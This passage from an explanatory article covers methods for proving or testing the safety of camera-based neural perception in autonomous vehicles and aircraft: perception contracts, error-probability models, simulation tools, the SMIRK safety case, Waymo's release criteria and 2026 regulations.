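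| Perception contract | A limit on the error in the network's estimate | The car never reaches an unsafe state | The network always stays within the limit |
| Geometric camera model | Formulas for where each object appears in the image | The car never reaches an unsafe state | The scene contains only what the formulas describe |
| Generative network | A second network that draws images from states | The car never reaches an unsafe state | The second network can draw every image the camera might record |
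| Statistical checking | A driving simulator | An estimated failure rate | The simulator and the mix of scenarios match the road |

### A contract for lane keeping

A perception contract leaves images out of the proof altogether. Let s be the car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane. Ten times a second, the network estimates s from a camera image, and the controller steers so that

next s = s − 0.3 × estimate

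The contract is that the estimate is always within 0.4 metres of s. The next offset is then 0.7s, plus or minus at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 metres. If the lane allows 0.668 metres either way and the car starts inside it, the next offset is at most

0.7 × 0.668 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.588

The car is still in its lane, so the same argument applies to the next image and every later one. The lane is therefore an invariant. In the long run the car settles within 0.4 metres of the middle, because 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.4. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the network.

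The drawback is that somebody has to show that the network meets the contract. Mitra and colleagues explain that a network verifier can't do this, because it checks the outputs for a given set of images, while the contract relates the output to the car's true position, which isn't part of the image. Engineers have to collect images from known positions and measure the errors.

A contract is easier to meet if it allows as much error as safety permits. In the lane example, the car stays in its lane as long as the error is at most

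(0.668 − 0.7|s|) / 0.3

That is 2.2 metres when the car is in the middle of the lane and 0.67 metres when it is at the edge. A single limit of 0.4 metres is much stricter than necessary in the middle.

Hsieh and colleagues built a contract of this kind for a simulated electric car that used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells and collected at least 300 simulated images for each. In each cell, they fitted a formula to the network's typical estimates, then calculated how far an estimate could differ from the formula without breaking the safety requirement. They used a program checker called CBMC to confirm that the controller's code was safe with any estimate within those limits, and measured how often the network's actual estimates fell within them.

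In several of the smallest cells it did so more than 90% of the time, but in a band of cells around the middle of the lane it hardly ever did. This was because of the requirement that a measure of the car's tracking error never grow. In the lane example, requiring that the offset never grow would allow the network an error no larger than the offset itself, which is zero in the middle of the lane. No camera network could be that accurate, and a car in the middle of its lane doesn't need it to be. Hsieh and colleagues make the same point about their own failed cells and suggest looking for a better invariant.

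They also warn against treating the match rate as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions evenly across the lane, on straight roads, by day and at dawn. A real car spends most of its time near the middle of the lane and sometimes drives in the rain.

### A contract that holds in 99.9% of frames

Suppose tests show that the lane-keeping network meets its contract in 99.9% of images. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 an hour and breaks the contract on about 36 of them. The proof no longer guarantees anything after the first breach, and if breaches are independent, there is an even chance that one occurs in the first 70 seconds.

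Whether the car leaves its lane depends on the size and timing of the errors. Suppose every bad estimate is wrong by 1.2 metres in the same direction, and the car has already drifted the full 0.4 metres that the contract allows in the long run. After one bad image, its offset is at most 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.64 metres, so it stays in its lane by about 3 centimetres. If the next image is bad too, the offset can reach 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.36 = 0.81 metres, which takes the car out of its lane. The same can happen if the second bad image comes at any time in the next half second, before the car has steered back far enough.

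If the bad images fall at random, two will come that close together about once every five hours. But suppose they come in blocks of ten, because low sun blinds the camera for a second at a time. The network still meets its contract in 99.9% of images, but now the car could leave its lane every 17 minutes. Blocks are the more realistic pattern, for the same reason that the pedestrian detector's misses come in runs. (Clustering isn't always worse. If a single bad image were enough to push the car out, the same number of bad images in fewer blocks would mean fewer departures.)

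One way to reduce breaches is to widen the limits until they cover nearly all the errors seen in tests, and then check whether the proof still holds. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this for a simulated aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to follow the centre line of a runway at 5 m/s. With limits that covered 99.68% of the errors on test images, they could verify that the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of the line for 20 seconds. With limits that covered 99.7%, the worst errors could push it off the runway. The researchers then found other controller settings that were safe at 99.7%.

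This analysis allows the worst error within the limits at every moment, so it covers errors that persist in one direction. It doesn't cover the largest 0.3% of errors. Lin and colleagues also studied a simulated rover that steers with a neural network and navigates in the dark, where its position error grows by 10 centimetres every second until it turns its headlights on. They calculated how long it could safely drive without them. They also ran 10,000 random simulations from each starting state for the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate, but these missed many of the unsafe states. Random errors mostly cancel out, and a crash may need errors that all point the same way.

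Engineers can also use a contract while the car is driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) start from the network's estimate and work out which true states could have produced it. If perception reports a gap of 40 metres and the true gap could be anything from 33 to 45, the controller acts as if it were 33. Miao and colleagues learned these ranges from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states in the CARLA simulator.

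Miao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the simulator gave the controllers the true state, all 54 were safe. With camera-based perception, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane, partly because they had deliberately used extreme fog and rain. Their correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish.

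Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state fell outside the predicted range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also made a large difference. The correction fixed 6 of 15 failed scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks. The guarantee no longer holds when the true state falls outside the range, but a controller that tolerates larger errors may still keep the car safe.

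### Error probabilities for a taxiing aircraft

If a network makes mistakes too often for a contract, researchers can include the mistakes in the proof and calculate a probability instead. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The team ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and counted its mistakes in a confusion matrix. For the heading, the counts were:

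| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network reads its heading correctly 4,748 times out of 7,035, or 67.5% of the time. The team used such fractions as probabilities and combined them with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then added up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that lead to an unsafe state, such as leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees.

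One such route takes only two steps. In the team's model, an aircraft that is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead has a 27% chance of wrongly turning right. If it does, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again at the next step, which takes it past the heading limit. The chance of both turns happening is about 1%.

The team also tested a runtime check that looks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops retrying after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on those. The check reduces the chance of the two wrong turns to about 0.4%.

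These probabilities assume that every image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the test images. The 3.7% is the chance of a mistake with a fresh image. If glare on the tarmac caused the first wrong turn, it will probably still be there for the second, so the true chance is higher. The runtime check has the same weakness, because a second photograph taken a moment later will often fail for the same reason as the first.

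The table also gives a probability of zero to any mistake that didn't occur in the tests. None of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line was read as being on the right, but a true error rate of 0.75% would still produce that result 5% of the time. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out the mistakes they hadn't observed. The calculations with intervals also couldn't get past four steps within two hours, whereas the version without them handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

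*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of the independence problem by using a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose half of all journeys take place in bright light and half in the dark. A single table for both would give an error rate of 27.4% and a 2.1% chance of three errors in a row. But the chance of three errors in a row is 9.8% on a dark journey and almost zero on a bright one, so the true average is 4.9%, more than twice the single-table figure. The single table gives too low a figure because using it amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one image to the next.

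Watson and colleagues can then combine the risks from different conditions. If the aircraft taxis from sunlight into shade, its total risk is the risk in the sunlight plus the risk in the shade, given where the aircraft is when it enters the shade. They also derive a limit on the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. Besides the aircraft, they applied the method to a simulated model racing car, with separate tables for straight track, left turns and right turns. They still treat the errors within each condition as independent.

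Mitra and colleagues describe a version for road driving, in which a simulated car approaches a pedestrian. This version uses different error tables for different distances, since a detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian who is far away.

### Formulas and networks that produce images

Other researchers keep the perception network in the proof and model the camera. The simplest camera model is a pinhole, for which geometry gives the position of every point in the image. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

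u = F · X / Z

pixels from the middle of the picture, where F depends on the lens and the sensor. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, F is about 1,663. A lane marking 1.75 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead then appears 291 pixels to the right of the middle. If the car moves 10 centimetres to the left, the marking shifts by 17 pixels. Each position of the car therefore gives a definite image, and a range of positions gives a set of images that a program can pass through the network.

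Mitra and colleagues describe two studies of this kind. The first, on landing an aircraft by camera, rewrites the camera formulas as extra layers of the neural network so that an ordinary network verifier can check both together. The engineer needs a new camera model for each runway. The second, on a vehicle driving on artificial roads made of flat triangles, divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image, and checks the network once for each region. The largest scene had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. A later version handles much larger problems by giving each pixel a range of values, but scenes made of triangles are still much simpler than a real street with trees and wet tarmac.

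The 2025 method by Estornell and colleagues handles pictures in which different objects move in different ways. In one test, a neural network controls a simulated two-link arm using only a picture of it. The first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates about the moving end of the first. The method uses the possible angles of the links to calculate limits on every pixel, then on the network's command, and finally on the arm's next position. The arm is guaranteed to stay within these final limits. The other tests were balancing a pole and swinging a pendulum. In all three, a programmer had drawn the whole scene and knew exactly how every part could move.

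When nobody can write formulas for a scene, a neural network can learn to generate images of it. Researchers have trained a generative adversarial network on images of a taxiway to produce a plausible picture for any position of the aircraft. They connected its output to the input of the steering network. The combined network takes in a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so existing closed-loop verifiers can analyze it.

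The guarantee covers only the pictures that the generative network can produce. If its training images contained no puddles, it may never produce one, in which case the proof doesn't cover puddles. The researchers measured how well the generated pictures covered a collection of real photographs, but even good coverage of that collection doesn't guarantee coverage of everything the camera might record. Estornell and colleagues avoid learned image models for this reason.

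Mitra and colleagues describe a study that applies the same idea to the model racing car that crashed in the unmodified hallway, where reflective surfaces made lidar rays disappear. The study starts with exact formulas for the lidar and adds noise learned from real measurements. A separate classifier predicts which rays will go missing, and Verisig then analyzes the car, its controller and the learned noise together. The proof therefore accounts for the missing rays that caused the real crashes, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the classifier predicts them.

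### Scenic and VerifAI

None of these methods can yet handle the complete software of a self-driving car, but simulation can, because it only has to run the software. Scenic is a programming language for describing what to simulate. An engineer might write that a pedestrian steps out between 10 and 40 metres ahead, walking at 1 to 2 m/s, with the sun anywhere above the horizon. Each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, draws scenes from that distribution, runs them in a simulator such as CARLA, and checks each run against a temporal logic specification.

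The guarantee is statistical. If 3,000 random runs all meet the specification, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for miles without a death. That figure applies only to the simulator's version of the scenes the program describes. For long journeys, the engineer can split the scenario into short parts, simulate them in parallel and combine the results, if the specification can be checked part by part.

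VerifAI can also search for failures. Searching all possible images would take far too long, so one method starts without the perception network and finds the situations in which a perception error would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. For example, missing a pedestrian matters if she is in the car's path but not if she is behind a wall. The method then searches only those situations for images that fool the network. According to Mitra and colleagues, it has found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. Teams have also used Scenic and VerifAI on Boeing's taxiing system and on a full-size self-driving car, both in simulation and on the road.

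### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A sceptic can reply that all this work replaces one problem with another that is just as hard. Instead of proving directly that a camera network is safe on real roads, researchers have to prove that a dataset, a set of formulas or a simulator represents real roads, and nobody can do that either. Mitra and colleagues accept much of this. They write that guarantees based on a dataset hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain, and that the labelled images often come from simulators because real ones are expensive. They add that most of the methods treat each image separately, although real perception systems combine information over time, and that proofs need to keep up as developers retrain their networks.

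Image models still don't fully match real roads, but a stated assumption is easier to test than a general claim of safety. To test the lane-keeping contract, engineers need a car with a second, more accurate way to measure its position. They can then compare the network's estimate with the true offset in every image, without waiting for a crash.

Engineers can also run a new version of the network on the old recordings and count how often its estimates breach the contract, because the contract concerns only the estimate for each image. Crash statistics don't carry over to the new version, because it would have driven differently. The recordings do have to include positions near the edge of the lane.

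The amount of recorded driving this would take depends on how harmful the breaches are. If every block of bad images injured someone, the car could have only one block per 265,000 miles, or about 10,600 hours at 25 mph, to match the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The network that fails for a second every 17 minutes fails far more often than that. Showing that a better network meets the target would take about 800,000 miles without a block, the same distance as showing it by counting injuries. The contract therefore doesn't shorten the first test, but it could eliminate most of the driving needed to test each later version.

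Engineers also need to know whether a contract or an error table still applies in a new place. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure this. They use data from the original environment to calculate a range for each error probability, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behavior that those ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities fall within the old ranges. The result is a statement such as 90% confidence that the car behaves safely at least 95% of the time. The confidence falls if the new environment is very different from the original.

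Peper and colleagues calculate this confidence separately for each state of the car, then take the median because some states have too little data. Using the median could hide the most important failures. If perception works well in most of the lane but badly near the edge, where an error is most likely to take the car out of the lane, the median hardly changes. Their theorem combines the confidences more conservatively. They tested the method on an artificial example and on the underpowered car that has to climb a hill, this time with a camera to find its position.

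Monitoring during a drive is harder because the car's true position is unavailable, so the car can't check directly whether an estimate breaks the contract. It can still check for conditions in which breaches are likely. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts from a Scenic description of the operational design domain and learns a monitor that uses only quantities the car can measure. The monitor predicts when the car is about to leave the domain, so that the car can slow down or stop, but it will miss any danger that the description left out.

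An end-to-end model may produce no estimate of the car's position, but engineers can put the limit on its command instead. In the lane example, the proof also works if the network's steering moves the car by −0.3s, give or take 0.12 metres. To cover missed pedestrians, the contract would have to require the network to report every pedestrian within, say, 40 metres in at least one of any three successive images. Engineers can write this requirement without defining a pedestrian in pixels, since people can label the test images. Engineers can also prove that a car stops in time if its network meets the requirement. Evidence that the network meets it would still come from counting how often it fails.

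## Safety cases and government approval

A company that has proofs about some of its software, tests of the rest and a driving record must still decide whether to put the car on the road, and in many countries a government authority has to agree. The company and the authority usually want the evidence set out in a safety case, which could include a proof about a neural network. But Waymo's published criteria for releasing software don't include such proofs, and the rules governments are adopting focus on the whole vehicle.

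### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the developer argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car brakes for pedestrians on country roads in daylight. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the radar detects the person, the network recognises her as a pedestrian and the brakes work. The developer must support each smaller claim with evidence, such as a test report, or an explicit assumption. For road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, so the argument must address the remaining risk, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025).

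Safety cases became an alternative to fixed rules after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics had objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the dangers of their own systems thoroughly. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), some critics of safety cases think they give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

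Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built SMIRK with Swedish companies so that other researchers could study it. It runs only in a driving simulator, and it is Level 1 because it assists a human driver.

SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates when the car would hit it. If the collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that are too unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few hand-written rules, such as one that pedestrians can't be in the air, the car brakes at full power. The operational design domain is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with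 no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line.

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. In its six stages, engineers define what the component is for, set its safety requirements, collect data, train the network, check the network, and check it again inside the complete system. Each stage ends in an argument, and the process produces 34 documents, models and datasets.

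SMIRK's hazard analysis found two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. The team rated a missed pedestrian as easy for the driver to control, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as almost impossible to control. They then set numerical limits on the network's mistakes, mostly adapted from earlier work. For instance, the target of 93% correct detections comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team tested whether this target suited SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable injury rate.

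The team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and another 100 with simple shapes such as cones. They used three of the figures for training, two for the developers' own tests and three for the final check. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final check on 208,884 images, which show only three people: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

The network draws a box around each person it finds. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by this box and the true one was at least half the area that the two covered together. The main results of the final check were:

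| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of all images within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

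The detector alone made too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The complete system therefore fails the last requirement in the table, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The test results record a pass, but they use a limit of 3%.

The system's miss rate was higher for the road worker than on average. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each figure appeared in the same set of scenes, so about a third of the 92,592 images within 50 metres should show him. The system missed him in more than 8% of those, above the 7% limit. The figures in the network's training data wore casual or business clothes, which may be why the system missed him in his working clothes. Borg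 and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and show that the system meets its limits for them, but they don't discuss the road worker.

Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it ignores later images of that object, so a single wrong rejection before braking begins could prevent the car from braking.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and did so again when the team varied the scenarios' numerical settings by up to 10%. The road worker appeared in only eight of these 50 runs. If each run depended on one image with an 8% chance of being wrongly rejected, the system would still pass all eight about half the time.

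The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, a businesswoman ran towards it from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and it hit her at 15.99 m/s. A car that braked at 7 m/s² from the start would have slowed to about 6 m/s, so SMIRK must have braked much later. The recorded delay was zero, but the team measured it from the moment the radar first reported the danger, so a late radar report would not have counted as a delay.

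The safety case also assumes that the requirements are right. Missing 7% of pedestrians might be acceptable when a driver is watching the road but would be hard to defend in a robotaxi. The simulator contains only what the team put there, so the low rate of false detections has not been tested against dogs, bins or posters of people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found companies very reluctant to be publicly associated with anything that might suggest liability, which may help explain why so few complete safety cases are public.

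SMIRK's safety case is still valuable because an outsider can find the road worker in the published figures, which would be impossible with a summary that reported only a pass.

### Where a proof would fit

AMLAS lets engineers check the trained network by either testing or formal verification. The SMIRK team chose testing because it is much more mature for networks of this kind. A verifier could in principle fill the gaps between their tests. The scenes with a crossing pedestrian started at distances ten metres apart, and a proof might cover every distance in between for one figure in one pose, but not for another person in different clothes. Even that proof would be ambitious, since the 2026 verification competition used a cut-down detector and its proofs allowed only small changes to single images.

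A proof about the braking would be much easier. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), a car that is four seconds from a stationary pedestrian is 78 metres away. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 27 metres to stop, so it can travel 51 metres before braking. That takes 2.6 seconds, enough time for 26 images at ten a second. An engineer could prove that the car stops in time if the system accepts the pedestrian in at least one of those images. That condition is a perception contract, so the safety case would pair the proof with test results showing that perception meets it. The safety case would also include the assumption that the road is dry.

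Attempting this proof would also expose the problem with permanent rejections. If the anomaly detector wrongly rejects the first image, the other 25 can't reverse the rejection, and the proof fails. The engineer would have to change the rule that makes rejections permanent or require perception to get the first image right.

Evidence from before release can also reduce the amount of driving needed afterwards. Researchers have developed ways to combine the two with Bayesian reasoning, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), including a conservative version that avoids overestimating safety. Suppose a car has a death rate of either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles. After n hundred million miles without a death, the odds that it is the safer kind are

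odds after = odds before × e^((2 − 0.1)n)

A team that is 95% confident at the start is 98% confident after 50 million miles, while a team that starts at 50% needs about 205 million miles to reach 98%. A proof could justify some of the higher starting confidence, but only for the kinds of crash it covers, and only if its model is realistic.

### How Waymo approves a release

The industry has no agreed way to judge whether a self-driving car is ready, as Waymo (2025) acknowledges in an account of its own method. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release.

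Two of the criteria compare the car with human drivers. In one, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start, and compare the software's response with that of a modeled driver who is sober and watching the road. In the other, they predict crash rates at each level of severity and compare them with a human benchmark. Four more criteria cover obeying traffic law, dealing with pedestrians and cyclists, not getting stuck in dangerous places, and handling situations that could cause serious injury. For the last, engineers also track how often they discover new situations of this kind, because regular discoveries suggest that many are still unknown.

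The other six are mostly about the company's own work. They cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking that the system meets its written requirements, assessing software bugs, managing known risks, and monitoring cars in service.

The person responsible for each method writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior managers uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board approves the targets in advance, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. Favarò and colleagues don't think the risks can yet be added up into one number, so the board weighs the results together. One bad result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases.

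The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, or limit the number of miles driven. For example, if the injury rate might be as high as two per million miles, a limit of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of injuries at or below one.

None of the twelve criteria requires a proof about a neural network. Under the criterion on written requirements, each requirement needs explicit, measurable checks, and a proof could presumably serve as one. Favarò and colleagues intend the criteria for any design, so one would not expect the criteria to name a particular technique. They don't publish the targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether a release passed easily or only just. The reviewers who look for weaknesses in the safety case are independent of the teams they review, but they work for Waymo.

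In 2026, closed freeway lanes were a hard test of this process. Monitoring led Waymo to restrict freeway driving, as it should under the last criterion, but the company then released an update that did not solve the problem.

Other developers have given less detailed public accounts. Favarò and colleagues mention Aurora, which has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik, which has committed to having its safety assessment validated.

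### What governments ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, according to UN News (2026). According to *ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, they must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case for the entire driving task, and report on the vehicles after they go into service.

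The rules exist in two versions because they come under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a country that accepts the regulation also accepts approvals granted by other countries that have accepted it. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement, but they voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The version under the 1958 agreement is still listed as a draft in the United Nations notice (2026), which gives countries six months to object.

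Under these rules, assessors judge the vehicle and its manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. An assessor may look inside a learned component if the safety case depends on it. A manufacturer could include a proof, but the published outline of the rules doesn't require one.

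The quality of the assessment is therefore important, especially under the 1958 agreement, where a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others. When Switzerland asked what powers authorities have over a vehicle approved elsewhere, Britain's representative replied that the provision applied only to the authority granting the approval. Guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply is still a draft. Countries may adopt it in March 2027, two months after the rules are due to take effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

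In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University analyses how the regulation deals with software that nobody can fully inspect. Eriksson finds that its scenario tests evaluate the behavior of the whole system, not the workings of particular components. The regulation also limits each system to its operational design domain and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale.

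Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for judging self-driving vehicles. According to the National Law Review (2026), the June 2026 draft has ten principles and aims for the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles describe what a vehicle should do on the road, such as obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding to emergency services, but not how its software should work.

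Under one of the British principles, comparisons with human drivers should use data on unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding people driving in similar places. This is stricter than it looks, because crash statistics can't supply such data. A developer would probably have to use a model of a careful driver in simulated conflicts, as Waymo does, and show that the model is realistic.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. China's rules therefore start from the same combination of management system, safety case and whole-vehicle testing. The added provisions could require more information about individual components, but the delegate's description does not mention neural networks.

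The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Instead, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which were written largely for cars with human drivers. NHTSA has studied how 81 of those standards could apply to automated vehicles. It also collects reports of crashes involving automated systems, and in 2026 it sought to renew that program with lighter reporting requirements. Neither certification to these standards nor crash reporting involves assessing a learned component before release.

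The American vote for the UN rules doesn't make them US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of the rules, and to give reasons if it decides it can't. In October, NHTSA sent the UN working group a list of possible chapters that included safety cases, work zones and verification, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). For now, states decide whether driverless cars may operate, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

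### Evidence that arrives after release

Eriksson argues that the European approach never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. Authorities approve a vehicle on limited evidence, watch it on public roads, and adjust both the rules and the technology as they learn. Testing a product is then no longer separate from selling it, and every road user becomes a subject in a continuing experiment.

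The description also fits the UN rules, which depend heavily on monitoring. Whether it is a serious criticism depends partly on the alternative, which is human drivers. On city streets, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Delaying such cars until every uncertainty was resolved would also lead to deaths. But regulators have the injury data only because the cars have already driven many millions of miles. A new company has no such record, and other people on the road haven't agreed to take part in collecting one.

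There are good practical reasons to judge the whole vehicle. The same tests apply whether a car uses separate modules, a single large network or no learned components. A regulator who demanded a proof about every network would currently have to refuse any car that drives by camera, even if it injured very few people. Road data also reflect worn brakes, dirty sensors and other drivers' mistakes, which a proof may leave out. Authorities can tighten the rules as the data come in. The AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, supported the UN draft because it sets performance requirements instead of prescribing a design.

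Researchers who favour proof can reply that road data come too late for rare hazards. A new company running 100 cars day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year. A fault that injures someone once in 10 million miles would take more than five months, on average, to cause its first injury. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over the same distance, so one more would hardly change the company's figures. Investigators might recognise the fault from that one crash, but only after someone had been hurt.

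Trying to prove that a driving network is safe, even if the proof fails, can reveal faults that ordinary driving may not, and can do so before the car leaves the simulator. Prebet and colleagues' verifier found thousands of unsafe regions in the first highway network they trained. A regulator who looked only at a record of ordinary driving could easily have approved that network.

This reply is convincing for hazards that engineers can describe with a few measured quantities, such as the gap to the car in front. It is much weaker for closed lanes, school buses and flooded roads, where the hard part is recognising the situation. Monitoring can also sometimes lead to restrictions before anyone is hurt, since California barred Waymo from the state's freeways without any reported injury from the autumn incidents.

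Regulators could ask for proofs where they are practical without requiring them for every approval. For example, if a manufacturer relies on a runtime monitor to keep a safe following distance, an authority could ask for a proof of the monitor's rule and evidence that its distance measurements are accurate enough. The UN's safety case allows this, and the guidance due for a vote in March 2027 could explain what such evidence should contain.
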